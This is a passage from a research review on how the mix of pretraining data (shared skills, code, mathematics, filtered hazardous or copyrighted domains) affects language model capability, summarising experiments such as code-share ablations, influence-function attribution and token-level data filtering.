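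The weakest assumption is that domains share no rare skills. Accounting and tax law, for example, share many specialised concepts. Dai and Zheng tested the assumption on synthetic data by increasing the fraction of rare skills that several domains shared, and the error stayed low with up to 40% overlap. They explain that a skill found in several domains keeps roughly the same overall frequency when the mixture changes, so the model continues to learn it or ignore it as before, and its contribution to the loss barely changes.

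That robustness is a drawback for anyone interested in general capability, because a formula that treats shared skills as a constant can predict the best mixture without measuring how much any domain contributes to those skills. Dai and Zheng also leave unseen domains and downstream tasks to future work.

### A worked example

Suppose two domains, general text and one private domain, compete for a model's 400 units of capacity, and the loss on each is 1/x, where x is the capacity it gets. Training minimises the sum of the two losses, each weighted by the domain's share h of the training mixture. At the optimum, moving a little capacity from one domain to the other doesn't reduce the weighted loss, so h/x² must be equal for both. Each domain's capacity is therefore proportional to the square root of its share.

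With 90% general text and 10% private data, the square roots of the shares are in the ratio 3 to 1, so general text gets 300 units and private data gets 100. With equal shares, each gets 200. The private domain's loss then falls by half, from 1/100 to 1/200, while the general domain's loss rises by 50%, from 1/300 to 1/200. Private data therefore gives only a narrow advantage here.

A model trained only on general text would already use all its capacity in the best way for general text, so adding private data could only take capacity away, however that capacity is divided. Private data can help the general domain only if it teaches something the model also needs for general text and has not yet learned well enough from it.

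Now add a block of shared skills. Dai and Zheng assume that the model learns these completely, but suppose that it has not seen enough examples. The run has 100 units of data, and each unit of general text contains one lesson in the shared skills. The loss from imperfect shared skills is 1 divided by the number of lessons, and it adds to the loss on both domains. The 400 units of capacity are still only for specialised skills. Everything then depends on how many lessons a unit of private data contains. The table gives the losses in thousandths:

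| Case | General loss, 10% private | General loss, 50% private | Private loss, 10% private | Private loss, 50% private |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No shared skills | 3.3 | 5.0 | 10.0 | 5.0 |
| One lesson per unit of private data | 13.3 | 15.0 | 20.0 | 15.0 |
| Three lessons per unit of private data | 11.7 | 10.0 | 18.3 | 10.0 |

If private data is only as instructive as general text, the number of lessons stays at 100 whatever the mixture, and the general domain still does worse. If private data contains three lessons per unit, the larger share raises the total from 120 lessons to 200. The gain in shared skills then outweighs the lost capacity, so loss falls in both domains. The general domain breaks even when private data contains about 1.6 lessons per unit. Above about 36, the general domain does worse again, because a 10% share already supplies so many lessons that more add little.

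Private data can also be added to the general text instead of replacing it. In the earlier mixture of 90 units of general text and 10 of private data, with one lesson each, adding 80 more units of private data lowers the general loss from 13.3 to 10.6. A company could easily report this as broad transfer, but 80 more units of general text would have lowered the loss to 8.7. The gain comes from the extra training, and private data is the less efficient way to get it.

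The result in the toy case also depends on whether the model is short of data or capacity. With a hundred times as much data and the same capacity, the model learns the shared skills almost perfectly at any mixture, and the instructive private data again harms the general domain. A developer that is short of good data but has spare capacity is in the best position to gain broadly from private data.

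### When a domain gets no capacity at all

In the toy case every domain gets some capacity, because the first units always reduce its loss a lot. But in a large collection of unrelated, equally common facts, each unit of capacity brings the same modest reduction in loss. The model therefore doesn't learn these facts until capacity used on the rest of the mixture would reduce loss by less.

*Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (Gu, Lyu et al., 2025) trained models of the Pythia design on web text mixed with invented biographies. Each biography gave a fictional person a birth date, birthplace, university, subject and employer. A model with 70 million parameters, trained on 320,000 biographies, remembered almost none of them when they made up a quarter of the data or less, and its recall began to climb steadily only above 30%. With a 410-million-parameter model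 and four times as many biographies, accuracy was near zero at a share of 30% and reached 80% at a share of 40%. Training for longer barely helped. At a share of 20%, the smaller model saw each biography about 3,000 times and still remembered almost nothing.

The threshold falls as a power law in model size, so a share that is useless to a small model can be enough for a large one. Someone who first tests a private archive on a small model may therefore find no benefit, even though a larger model trained on the same mixture would learn the material. Gu and colleagues found similar jumps when they mixed in exercises on calculating the slope of a line, so the effect is not confined to facts.

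They also found two remedies that make each fact appear more often while the collection's share of the mixture stays the same. One is to train on a random part of the collection, and the other is to add compact rewrites of the facts. Halving a collection doubles how often the model sees each remaining fact, so a model can learn more from half an archive than from all of it. However, the biographies were random and shared only grammar with web text. A real archive probably has more in common with other domains, and the model might learn that common part at a much lower share.

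Li, Gu and Zhang (2026), in *Capacity-Aware Mixture Law Enables Efficient LLM Data Optimization*, give further evidence that a model divides its capacity unevenly as it grows. They trained models of three sizes on one fixed mixture of mathematics and general knowledge. Going from the small model to the large one reduced the loss on mathematics 2.4 times as much as going from small to medium, and the loss on knowledge 4.3 times as much. If each domain's capacity grew in proportion to model size, these two ratios should be about equal, provided the domains have similar scaling exponents. Li and colleagues conclude that training reallocates capacity as models grow.

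Their fitted law therefore recommends more knowledge data and less mathematics and code for larger models. They fitted it on mixture-of-experts models, which activate only some of their parameters for each token. The largest had 150 million active parameters. When they trained a model with 1.2 billion active parameters on the mixture their law recommended, it averaged 53.2% on seven benchmarks, compared with 52.6% using Shukor and colleagues' law and 49.6% using the best mixture found by hand. The improvement over the hand-made mixture is worthwhile, but the difference between the two laws is too small to settle which is right. If the trend continues to much larger models, knowledge data should make up a growing share of the mixture.

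### Facts and procedures

The theory doesn't identify which kinds of data teach shared skills. Attribution studies investigate this by starting with a model's answer and looking for the training documents that affected it. The exact method would be to retrain the model without each document in turn, which would take far too much compute. Influence functions instead estimate the effect of removing a document from how a slight change in its training weight would change the model's parameters and hence the probability of the answer.

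Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, applied this method to two Cohere models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters. They sampled 5 million documents, or 2.5 billion tokens, from the data both models had trained on. They then scored each document's influence on each model's answers to 40 factual questions, such as the height of the tallest mountain, and 40 reasoning questions. The reasoning questions covered two-step arithmetic, the slope of a line between two points, and simple equations.

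For factual questions, the influential documents often contained the answer, while for reasoning questions they tended to demonstrate a method. The answer appeared among the 500 most influential documents for 55% of the smaller model's factual questions and 30% of the larger model's. For reasoning questions, the figures were 7.4% and zero. The sample did contain the answers to many of the arithmetic steps, but in documents with little influence. For the slope questions, documents that gave the procedure in code or as a formula were among the top 100 for 16 of the smaller model's 20 questions and all 20 of the larger model's.

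A document that influenced the answer to one slope question also tended to influence the answers to others, while the documents that influenced answers to different factual questions were mostly unrelated. In Dai and Zheng's terms, procedures resemble shared skills and facts resemble specialised ones. This suggests that private data full of worked methods is more likely to improve general capability than private data full of records.

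It is less certain how broadly domains share. The influence scores were mostly uncorrelated between different types of reasoning, so a page about slopes didn't seem to help much with equations. The study found sharing between questions that use the same procedure, which is much narrower than sharing between law and physics. Code is the best candidate for broader sharing. StackExchange supplied ten times as many of the most influential documents for reasoning as its share of the data would suggest, and other code sources supplied twice as many. However, these sources were similarly over-represented among the documents that most reduced the probability of the model's answers, so the finding doesn't show that code helps on balance.

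Ruis and colleagues could examine only a small part of the pretraining data, so the models might reason from rare documents that the sample missed. They consider this unlikely because the influential documents were plainly relevant. They also left out the fine-tuning data, held each network's attention layers fixed in the calculation, and measured the probability of an answer instead of its correctness. As a partial check on the method, they removed influential documents from the fine-tuning data of a 7-billion-parameter model and retrained it. Its accuracy fell more than when they removed the same number at random.

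The measured contrast between facts and procedures may also be overstated. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) describes work on tracing facts in which the most influential documents often did not state the fact, and seemed to teach the model what kind of answer to expect. Shared wording can also mislead. In earlier tests, a plain text search often found the source of a fact better than attribution did. When *DATE-LM* (2025) corrupted the labels so that matching words no longer identified the source, attribution did better.

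Attribution is an even weaker guide to which data a developer should buy or collect next. Matlin and colleagues point out that the scores of individual documents do not add up to the effect of the whole group. In an experiment they cite on reducing toxic language in a small model, dropping the 10% of documents with the most influence on toxicity reduced it by at most 10%. Dropping half of all documents reduced it by only 33% and made the model noticeably worse at predicting text. Documents that once taught a model a skill may also add nothing if other training data now covers that skill. For example, a developer whose public data already covers the slope of a line would gain little from a private archive of geometry lessons.

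## Code and mathematics as the clearest cases of broad transfer

Attribution studies suggest that code is rich in procedures that other tasks also need, but they can't show that adding code makes a model better overall. Testing that requires training models on different amounts of code and comparing them on tasks that involve no programming. Several groups have done this for code, and a few for mathematics, and they found gains outside programming, but also losses.

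### From conjecture to experiment

The claim that code improves general reasoning began as a guess about released models. In 2022, Yao Fu, Hao Peng and Tushar Khot speculated that training on code partly explained why OpenAI's second series of GPT-3 models was better than the first at step-by-step reasoning and at using distant parts of a text. The two series may also have differed in ways that outsiders could not see.

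In an early experiment, Ma, Yu and colleagues (*At Which Training Stage Does Code Data Help LLMs Reasoning?*, 2023) trained a 2.6-billion-parameter model on about 100 gigabytes of text and 50 gigabytes of Python, then compared it with two existing models trained on text alone. The code model beat the text model of the same size on all six reasoning tests, and one with 13 billion parameters on five. They concluded that code improves general reasoning with almost no harm to other abilities.

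The gains outside programming were small, however. Accuracy rose from 27.0% to 28.7% on Chinese law exams and from 45.9% to 46.1% on science questions. On logic it rose from 36.4% to 40.9%, which matches one more correct answer out of 22.

The amount of training data is a bigger problem. As Petty, van Steenkiste and Linzen (2024) point out in *How Does Code Pretraining Affect Language Model Task Performance?*, the code model trained on about 42 billion tokens and the text models on about 26.5 billion. Some or all of the gain could therefore have come from the extra training. Comparisons between released models have the same flaw. Meta made Code Llama by training Llama 2 further on code, so Code Llama has seen more data. Two models are also too few to show how much code is best.

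### Replacing text with code, and adding code to text

Petty and colleagues ran two experiments that avoid the problem, using models with 374 million parameters. The first kept the training total at 132 billion tokens and varied the share of code from zero to 90%. The second trained every model on 132 billion tokens of web text and added up to 132 billion tokens of code. The researchers also trained text-only models on the same enlarged totals. If performance on a task falls in both experiments, the code itself is probably hurting it, not only the loss of text.

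They first tested whether a model can combine familiar parts in new ways, for example by handling "hedgehog" as the subject of a sentence when it has only seen the word as an object. One task was to translate English sentences into a logical notation. On the harder sentences, in the version with simpler notation, the fitted line rises by 14.7 percentage points from no code to all code in the replacement experiment, and by 16.5 points in the additive one. The share of answers with balanced brackets barely changed, so the models had become better at working out who did what to whom, not merely at balancing brackets.

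Arithmetic with long numbers also improved. In the replacement experiment, accuracy peaked when code made up 40% to 50% of the data and then tended to fall. In the additive experiment it kept rising modestly.

Performance on other tasks got worse in both experiments, including turning active English sentences into passive ones, recognising an implied yes or no, identifying the shared meaning of related words, and answering general-knowledge questions. On the active-to-passive task, text-only models did better than models that had trained on code, given the same total amount of training.

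Petty and colleagues then looked at BigBench, a collection of 204 varied tasks, leaving out those about programming. On the multiple-choice tasks in the replacement experiment, more code made the changes in score more spread out (p = 0.0002) and raised their upper quartile (p = 0.006), but the change in the average was not significant. They describe code as helpful on balance, but their test supports the narrower claim that code helps a minority of tasks considerably and harms some others.

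### How much code is best

In *To Code, or Not to Code?*, Aryabumi, Su and colleagues (2025) at the AI company Cohere trained six models of 470 million parameters on 200 billion tokens each, with code making up 0%, 25%, 50%, 75%, 90% or 100% of the data. Average performance on 11 tests of reasoning in ordinary language was best at 25% code, 3.4% above the model with none. It held up until code reached 75%, then dropped quickly, ending 18.3% below the text-only model at 100%. Performance on factual questions fell as the share of code rose, by 3.4% at 25% code, 31% at 75% and 86% at 100%. All performance differences are percentages of the text-only model's score.

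As the share of code rises, reasoning performance peaks because the benefit of adding code shrinks while the harm from losing text grows. The first tokens of code teach a model things it learns slowly from text, and later tokens add less. Hoffmann and colleagues' scaling law gives a rough estimate of the harm, if its data term applies to the text alone. Going from no code to 25% cuts the text from 200 to 150 billion tokens and raises the data term by 11%. Going from 75% to 90% cuts it from 50 to 20 billion tokens and raises the term by 40%. For factual questions, even the first 25% of code seems to help less than the text it replaces, so the best share is close to zero.

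The 25% figure is imprecise because the experiment tested nothing between 0% and 25% or between 25% and 50%, so the true peak could be well to either side. In *Not-Just-Scaling Laws*, Liu, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) used 92 open models of 11 million to 110 billion parameters to fit a program that predicts a model's benchmark scores from its size, architecture and data. Above 20% to 25% code, scores improved on writing programs but fell on language tasks. They recommend 15% to 25% code as a compromise, and about 8% for a developer who cares only about language inference.

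The two studies therefore agree less than they appear to from their headline numbers. Aryabumi and colleagues found 25% code best for reasoning in language alone, while Liu and colleagues found a third of that best for a similar goal. The regression is limited because developers who use a lot of code may also differ in other ways, and many had not published their full mixtures. Liu and colleagues also trained a few 460-million-parameter models, and the results mostly agreed with the regression, though each model was trained on only 10 billion tokens.

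The best share of code also depends on which tests a researcher chooses. Fan, Paparas and colleagues (2026), in *The Magic Correlations*, trained small models at Google on nine mixtures with 25% to 45% code. As the share of code rose, scores fell on HellaSwag, a test of how everyday scenes continue (a correlation of −0.94), but rose on tests of social reasoning and hard school science. In the regression by Liu and colleagues, more code was also associated with lower scores on HellaSwag, but scores on the same science test were lower too.

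The order of code and text in training may matter as much as the quantity of each. Aryabumi and colleagues trained one model on 200 billion tokens of code and markup (such as web-page source), then on 200 billion tokens that were 90% text. It scored 8.8% higher on language reasoning than a model trained on 400 billion tokens of text, but about 14% lower on factual questions. The reasoning gain was larger than any fixed mixture produced, even though more than half the model's data was code or markup. Another model, trained first on an even mixture of code and text and then mainly on text, beat the text-only model by 8.2% on reasoning and 4.1% on facts. The pattern was the same at 2.8 billion parameters.

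Developers have been using more code in pretraining. Its share of the data rose from 4.5% in Meta's Llama 2 to 17% in Llama 3.

### Which property of code matters

The "code" in these studies includes explanations from GitHub and programming forums as well as programs, and the explanations might be what helps. When Aryabumi and colleagues replaced 15% of a code-only model's data with bug reports, forum threads and notebooks that mix code with commentary, its language reasoning improved by 6.3% while its programming got worse by 9.4%. However, a model trained only on code would probably benefit from any prose.

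In *What Really Improves Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhao, Fang and colleagues (2026) tested whether code improves mathematical reasoning. They assembled a corpus of about 10 trillion tokens and separated standalone programs, stripped of comments, from pages that combine code with explanation. They trained one model on everything and another without the standalone programs, keeping the mixed pages and replacing the programs with more data from all the other domains. The model trained with standalone code was much better at programming but scored 14.38% lower on mathematics on average. It scored 22.64% lower on MATH, a set of competition problems, and about the same on GSM8K, a set of school word problems. They attribute the gains in earlier studies to the mixed material.

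This is the strongest evidence against the claim that code improves reasoning in general, but the size of the loss is doubtful. Zhao and colleagues repeated the experiment on four other models, and averaging their listed mathematics scores gives a loss of only 3% to 6%. Code lowered the main model's score on olympiad problems by 47% but raised the scores of all four other models. The loss on MATH problems did recur in all four. Some loss is also to be expected, because removing the standalone code made room for more mathematics data. The experiment therefore partly shows that mathematics data is better than code for learning mathematics.

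Another experiment removed the mathematics data. Including it raised the main model's score on Codeforces, a collection of programming contest problems, by 37%, but lowered its score on predicting what a given program does by 17%. The contest result is not very reliable because scores on that test were mostly below 6%, and in a 5-billion-parameter model, mathematics data reduced the score from 5.85% to 1.17%.

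In *On Code-Induced Reasoning in LLMs*, Waheed, Wu and colleagues (2025) tried to find what makes code useful by damaging one property at a time. They prepared two sets of 120,000 instructions with answers, one in ordinary prose and one in code, with the code spread evenly over ten programming languages. They then fine-tuned models of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters on many altered versions of the code set and compared the results across 3,331 experiments. Some changes damaged the meaning, for example by replacing keywords with nonsense words or adding comments about astrology. Others changed the structure, by deleting all the spaces or rewriting each program as pseudocode, a flowchart or a numbered list of steps in prose.

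Changing the structure of code usually hurt performance more than damaging its meaning, especially on mathematics and programming tests. Code with misleading comments or invented keywords stayed competitive with the original. Pseudocode and flowcharts often worked as well as real code for everything except writing programs, and used far fewer tokens. Numbered prose lists of the same procedures generally worked worst. The benefit seems to come mainly from explicit steps and branches, and much less from the programming language or the correctness of the content.

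The comparison between versions of the same code is clean, but the comparison with the prose set is less so because the two sets contain different instructions. The models had also finished pretraining, so the fine-tuning may have brought out abilities they already had. *Not All Code Is Equal* (2026) reports that reasoning improved most when models were fine-tuned on programs of intermediate complexity, in experiments with 8,087 examples at each level of complexity.

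Zhao and colleagues got a related result in pretraining. They trained a simple classifier to tell code from ordinary web text, then used it to pick out the mathematical solutions that looked most like code. These tended to have indented steps, explicit subgoals and a check at the end. Replacing part of the existing mathematics data with these solutions, without increasing the total, raised mathematics scores by 17.56% on average and lowered programming scores by only about 1%. Performance on the easy GSM8K problems fell by 6.29%, perhaps because those need little structure. The chosen solutions were also about five times as long as usual, so layout may not explain the whole gain.

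### Synergy and interference

Two domains show synergy if together they give more than the sum of their separate effects, and interference if they give less. Hamidieh, Mackey and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Domain-Aware Scaling Laws Uncover Data Synergy*, estimated both from 52 open models of 70 million to 20 billion parameters. They sorted the training data into eight domains (books, code, encyclopedias, law, mathematics, question-and-answer sites, science and web pages) and used 11 benchmarks. The first version of their law, in the notation used earlier for Hoffmann and colleagues' law, is

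L = E + A/N^a + (B/D^b) · Π (h_k · D)^(−γ_k · h_k)

The product runs over the domains, h_k is the share of domain k, and each benchmark has its own constants. A positive γ_k means that tokens from domain k reduce the loss on that benchmark faster than the baseline rate, and a negative one means more slowly. Shukor and colleagues' law, by contrast, puts the mixture in a separate term, so a good mixture doesn't change how quickly more data reduces the loss.

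For example, the coefficient of code on HumanEval, a test of writing short Python functions, is 0.47. If code makes up 10% of a run of 100 billion tokens, its factor in the product is (10^10)^(−0.047), or 0.34, so the data term falls to about a third. The law was fitted to scores converted to a common rank-based scale, so the calculation is a better guide to the direction of an effect than to its size.

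Hamidieh and colleagues fit the ordinary scaling law separately to models trained on each data mixture. For one large open mixture, the data exponent b on HumanEval is 0.45, and it falls to 0.18 when code is removed. Ten times more data therefore divides the data term by 2.8 with code and by only 1.5 without it. HumanEval is a programming test, so this result shows only that a model needs code in its training data to become good at programming.

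The coefficients for other pairs of domain and benchmark are better evidence of broad transfer. Mathematics has a coefficient of 1.34 on HumanEval and 1.44 on a second programming test, both larger than code's own. Code has a coefficient of 0.88 on IFEval, a test of following instructions. Books and encyclopedias have coefficients of −0.90 and −0.69 on HumanEval, so a developer who wants a good programming model should use little of either. The estimates for mathematics should be treated with caution, because it never makes up more than a few percent of any mixture and the law has to extrapolate beyond that.

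A second version of the law adds a term for each pair of domains, which depends on the scarcer of the two and is zero if either is absent. The largest pair coefficients are 2.55 for code with science and 2.40 for code with mathematics, and the clearest negative one is for mathematics with books. For each benchmark, the law multiplies the pair coefficient by the sum of the two domains' own coefficients, so a positive pair coefficient amplifies their combined effect, whether that effect is helpful or harmful.

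The evidence for these pairs is thin. Adding them raised the median share of variation explained in held-out models only from 90.6% to 91.2%, and the mean fell slightly. The law's 28 pair terms are estimated from 52 models, whose mixtures differ along just two main directions, one of which is the share of code. A synergy between code and science would therefore be hard to tell from one between code and mathematics. Hamidieh and colleagues describe the estimates as associations rather than causal effects.

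They did test the single-domain coefficients by training new models. For each of three benchmarks, they used the law to choose a mixture that should be good and one that should be bad, and compared both with an equal mixture of seven domains. For HumanEval, the good mixture was 50% mathematics and 40% code, and the bad one was 50% books and 40% encyclopedias. The table shows the resulting losses in bits per byte, where lower is better:

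| Model size and benchmark | Equal mixture | Predicted best | Predicted worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 million, HumanEval | 1.268 | 1.110 | 1.503 |
| 30 million, GSM8K | 1.818 | 1.779 | 1.935 |
| 30 million, IFEval | 1.451 | 1.513 | 1.551 |
| 150 million, HumanEval | 0.868 | 0.721 | 1.058 |
| 150 million, GSM8K | 1.643 | 1.402 | 1.591 |
| 150 million, IFEval | 1.366 | 1.324 | 1.365 |

The predicted best mixture beat the predicted worst in all six cases. Comparison with the equal mixture is a harder test, and there the predictions did not always hold. The equal mixture beat the predicted best on IFEval at the smaller size and lost to the predicted worst on GSM8K at the larger size. These runs used only the single-domain coefficients, so they don't test the synergy between code and mathematics. The models were also tiny and trained on at most 5 billion tokens.

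### What sets code and mathematics apart

Code and mathematics are unusual because they contain explicit procedures. A program specifies every step and what to do in each case, and a worked solution shows how each line follows from the one before. Ruis and colleagues found that documents of this kind had the most influence on a model's answers to reasoning questions. Most records that organisations keep, such as sales ledgers and hospital billing data, contain outcomes but usually not the reasoning that led to them.

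The steps can also be checked. A computer can parse a program, run it and test the output, and it can detect many errors in a formula. Developers use these checks to filter out bad data and generate more good data. Aryabumi and colleagues replaced a tenth of the web code in a code-only model's training with synthetic Python problems that had been formally verified. Language reasoning improved by 9% and programming by 44.9%, even though the synthetic set had only 3.2 billion tokens. Checkable answers also let developers reward a model for correct solutions.

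Explicit, checkable training data does not always transfer broadly, though. In the experiments in *Conditional Transfer from Controlled Pretraining Mixtures to Code* (2026), only 30% of the pretraining data varied. Models showed a detectable gain from practising 14 of 27 tasks, but the kinds of task they learned best were not the ones that most improved their programming. The paper recommends keeping real code dominant and limiting the share of synthetic data.

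Code is also plentiful. After filtering, Aryabumi and colleagues had 139 billion tokens of code and 180 billion of markup from one public collection, compared with 503 billion of general text. Mathematics is much scarcer, which is one reason developers write synthetic problems. Data in both domains is largely open. Zhao and colleagues took their code from public repositories, and their mathematics from arXiv and educational sites, supplemented with synthetic problems. Any well-funded developer can therefore already get data in the domains with the best evidence of broad transfer, and a private archive of ordinary code would mostly duplicate what is public.

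### Do they help only on tasks like themselves?

Much of the evidence fits the sceptical view that code and mathematics help mainly on tests that resemble them. Petty and colleagues tested the ability to combine familiar parts in new ways, using two kinds of output. Training on code helped when the answer was a logical formula and hurt when it was an English sentence. On other tests, the clearest gains were in arithmetic, and the losses were in general knowledge, common sense and fine points of language.

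But similar subject matter can't be the whole explanation. Hamidieh and colleagues measured the similarity of documents across domains with a model that turns each text into a list of numbers. Code had a similarity of 0.31 with both mathematics and science, while web pages and books had a similarity of 0.50 but showed no synergy. But this kind of measure mostly captures topic and wording, so it could miss similarities in how two domains set out steps.

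Some gains also appear on tests that don't resemble code. Aryabumi and colleagues found the 3.4% improvement on questions in ordinary English. In another comparison, an AI judge preferred the code-trained models' answers to 200 open-ended, non-programming questions by 6.6 points. The link between code and instruction-following also held when Hamidieh and colleagues fitted their law only to models with at least a billion parameters.

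Code and mathematics most plausibly help with tasks that require keeping track of several exact steps or producing output in a strict form. Such tasks go well beyond programming, but they are only part of general capability, and the gains on ordinary-language reasoning in these experiments were mostly below 10%. Nearly all the models were small, so the effect in a leading model could be larger or smaller.

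The choice of benchmarks can make this partial gain look general. Epoch AI's index includes many tests of mathematics and software engineering, so training on better code and mathematics data would raise a model's overall score even if its knowledge of the world did not improve.

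## What is lost when a domain is removed from training

Most experiments with code vary how much of it a model sees. Another approach is to remove a domain altogether, which should lower performance on most tasks if the domain improves general capability. This approach suits the question of private data, because a leading developer already has most public data and wants to know what one more domain would add to it.

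Safety researchers have run most of the experiments that remove a domain from training. They want to keep dangerous knowledge, such as how to make biological weapons, out of models without weakening their other abilities, so they measure performance both inside and outside the removed domain.

### Taking out medicine and keeping biology

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed medicine from the training data of language models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. They used medicine as a proxy for dangerous knowledge because models of that size know too little about weapons to measure a loss. They aimed to keep biology, a nearby domain. They drew a fairly fine line between the two, counting symptoms, treatments, drugs, human physiology and viruses as medicine, but not healthcare policy, psychiatry or childcare.

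One study compared two ways of removing medical material from training data. Document filtering drops every page that a classifier labels as medical. Token filtering keeps the page and either replaces its medical tokens with a placeholder or lets the model read them but ignores its errors on them during training. The document classifier flagged 18% of the pages, though only about half the tokens on those pages were medical. The token classifier found at least one medical token on about 77% of all pages. Document filtering therefore discards a lot of ordinary text and still leaves a good deal of medical text behind. When both methods reduced medical capability equally, token filtering reduced biology capability less.

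The filtered 1.8-billion-parameter models scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions, one Indian and one American. On MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, token filtering slightly lowered biology scores and had no noticeable effect on other sciences or non-scientific subjects. When another AI model graded written answers to common health questions, token filtering cut correctness scores at least tenfold. One answer attributed botulism to bullying and social media. Answers to ordinary instructions were about as good as without filtering.

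### Compute slowdown

Exam scores near chance can't fall much further, so they are a poor measure of how much capability is lost. Rathi and Radford therefore also measured the loss of capability in compute. They trained a filtered model with compute C_f, measured its loss on medical research articles, and estimated C_b, the compute an unfiltered model needs to reach the same loss. The compute slowdown is C_f/C_b. A slowdown of 1 means that filtering had no effect on this measure, and a slowdown of 10 means that the filtered model does only as well on medical text as an unfiltered model trained with a tenth of the compute.

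For the largest models, the slowdown was about 30-fold with document filtering and more than 7,000-fold when placeholders replaced the medical tokens. The models followed Hoffmann and colleagues' rule for balancing size and data, under which compute grows roughly as the square of the number of parameters. A 30-fold slowdown therefore means that a filtered model with 1.8 billion parameters predicts medical text about as well as an unfiltered one with 330 million. A 7,000-fold slowdown corresponds to an unfiltered model with only 22 million. This is smaller than any model in the main series, so the 7,000 figure is best taken as an order of magnitude.

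The figure of 30 is more relevant to data ownership, because archives consist of documents. A model from a developer with no medical documents would still learn some medicine from remarks scattered through other pages, and the gap between 30 and 7,000 gives a rough idea of how much. Some of the gap, though, comes from medical pages that the document classifier missed.

### Why the loss grows with scale

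Both slowdowns rose with model size, which follows from the scaling laws. Suppose loss on medical text falls with training compute C as C^(−α) for unfiltered models and C^(−β) for filtered ones. Setting the two losses equal gives a slowdown proportional to C_f^(1 − β/α), where C_f is the filtered model's compute. Rathi and Radford found that β was smaller than α, so the slowdown grows as a power of compute. If β were half of α, a hundred times the compute would make the slowdown ten times as large. The filtered models still got better at medicine as they grew, but more slowly than the unfiltered ones.

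Marosi and Antal (2026), in *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, offer an account of why the slope is shallower. They trained chess models on complete games, but for a chosen fraction of the moves made in check, training ignored the models' errors. They then compared models that were equally good at predicting everything else, and found that

odds(f) = f · odds(1) + (1 − f) · odds(0)

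Here f is the fraction of check examples that training kept, and the odds are those of choosing a legal escape from check over a move that leaves the king in danger. A model trained without check examples still had some skill, which it must have picked up from the rest of its training. Early in training, its odds were about 13% of those of a model trained on all the examples, and by the end they were 1.4%. The model kept getting better at escaping check as it improved generally, but models trained on check examples improved much faster. Among models equally good at everything else, size made no difference to the gap, so larger models have wider gaps because they progress further. The formula also worked for a 7-billion-parameter language model's knowledge of countries' capitals, but it needed extra fitted constants for other skills.

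Protein models, which learn from amino acid sequences much as language models learn from text, show the same pattern. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, trained models of 8 million to 3 billion parameters with and without viral proteins. One test was to predict how mutations affect a protein, scored by correlation with laboratory measurements. From the smallest model to the largest, the correlation for viral proteins rose by 0.196 when the training data included viral proteins, but by only 0.071 when they were removed. For non-viral proteins, it rose by about 0.23 in both cases. According to Maiwald and colleagues, *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) reports the same trend in language models of up to 5 billion parameters.

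Maiwald and colleagues' result on non-viral proteins is the best evidence in any of these studies that a removal did no harm elsewhere. Removing viral proteins from training changed the loss on non-viral proteins by at most 0.008 nats (the usual unit of loss) at every model size, compared with a gap of about 0.4 nats on viral proteins in the 650-million-parameter model. Most studies report only that they found no significant difference, which can mean that the test was too weak to find one. Maiwald and colleagues also tested for equivalence and could rule out a change larger than 0.02 nats. The removal also made the largest models slightly better at predicting which parts of a non-viral protein touch. However, the result comes from a single kind of sequence data, and protein families may share less with each other than subjects in text do.

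### Filtering hazardous science

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested removal at a larger scale, with 6.9-billion-parameter models trained on 550 billion tokens. A keyword filter dropped every document containing at least two terms from a list related to dangerous biology. This removed 8.4% of the documents in the main stage of pretraining and 9.4% of those in a short final stage. A narrower version passed the flagged documents to a classifier and dropped only those the classifier also labeled dangerous. The filtered models trained on as many tokens as the unfiltered one, so the experiment compares hazardous biology with an equal amount of other text.

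The table gives the percentage of correct answers. The hazardous biology column averages two tests on which guessing scores about 25%, and the last column averages MMLU and three tests of common sense and reading.

| Filter in main stage | Filter in final stage | Hazardous biology | MMLU | Four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 39.7 | 44.9 | 56.1 |
| Keywords | Keywords | 29.9 | 43.2 | 55.5 |
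| Keywords | Keywords and classifier | 30.4 | 44.8 | 57.9 |
| Keywords and classifier | Keywords and classifier | 30.5 | 43.9 | 57.4 |
| Keywords and classifier | Keywords | 31.0 | 43.2 | 56.2 |

Filtering removed most of the models' above-chance knowledge of hazardous biology, while their average score on general tests changed by between −0.5 and +1.8 points. Much of that change comes from one test, in which the model predicts the last word of a passage. Two models that differed only in the final-stage filter scored 47.3% and 54.1% on it. With that much variation between runs, the experiment could not reliably detect a loss of about one point in general capability.

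All four filtered models scored below the unfiltered one on MMLU, by 1.1 points on average. Lost biology knowledge alone could explain this drop. O'Brien and colleagues count four of MMLU's 57 subjects as biological. If a model fell from 45% to pure guessing on those four, and each subject counted equally, its MMLU score would drop by 1.4 points. A broad benchmark score can therefore change little even when a model loses all its knowledge of a subject.

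*Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker et al., Anthropic, 2025) removed text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the training data. The filtered data came from a larger pool so that the filtered and unfiltered models trained on the same number of examples. Filtering lowered accuracy on hazardous questions from 33.7% to 30.8%, a drop equal to a third of the unfiltered model's margin over guessing. Performance on MMLU, code and prose did not drop significantly, and the mathematics results were noisy. Stricter filtering mainly hurt harmless chemistry and biology. But the unfiltered model had little hazardous knowledge, so the experiment could show only a small effect.

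Together with Rathi and Radford's biology scores, this suggests that removing a scientific domain from training slightly reduces performance in the most closely related subjects and has no effect that these tests can detect on distant ones.

### Copyrighted books and newspapers

Copyright disputes have led to experiments that remove data by ownership instead of subject. Of the experiments in this section, the one below comes closest to testing a private data stock. After Norwegian publishers asked for compensation, the government had the National Library measure what their work contributes to language models. With two universities, the library trained 7-billion-parameter models on a base collection of 40 billion words and on an extended one of 82 billion. The extended collection added 26 billion words of copyrighted books and newspapers, plus more text in other languages to keep the balance.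 *The Impact of Copyrighted Material on Large Language Models* (de la Rosa, Mikhailov and colleagues, 2024) compares the models on 28 tasks in Norwegian, including summarising, translation, common sense and general knowledge.

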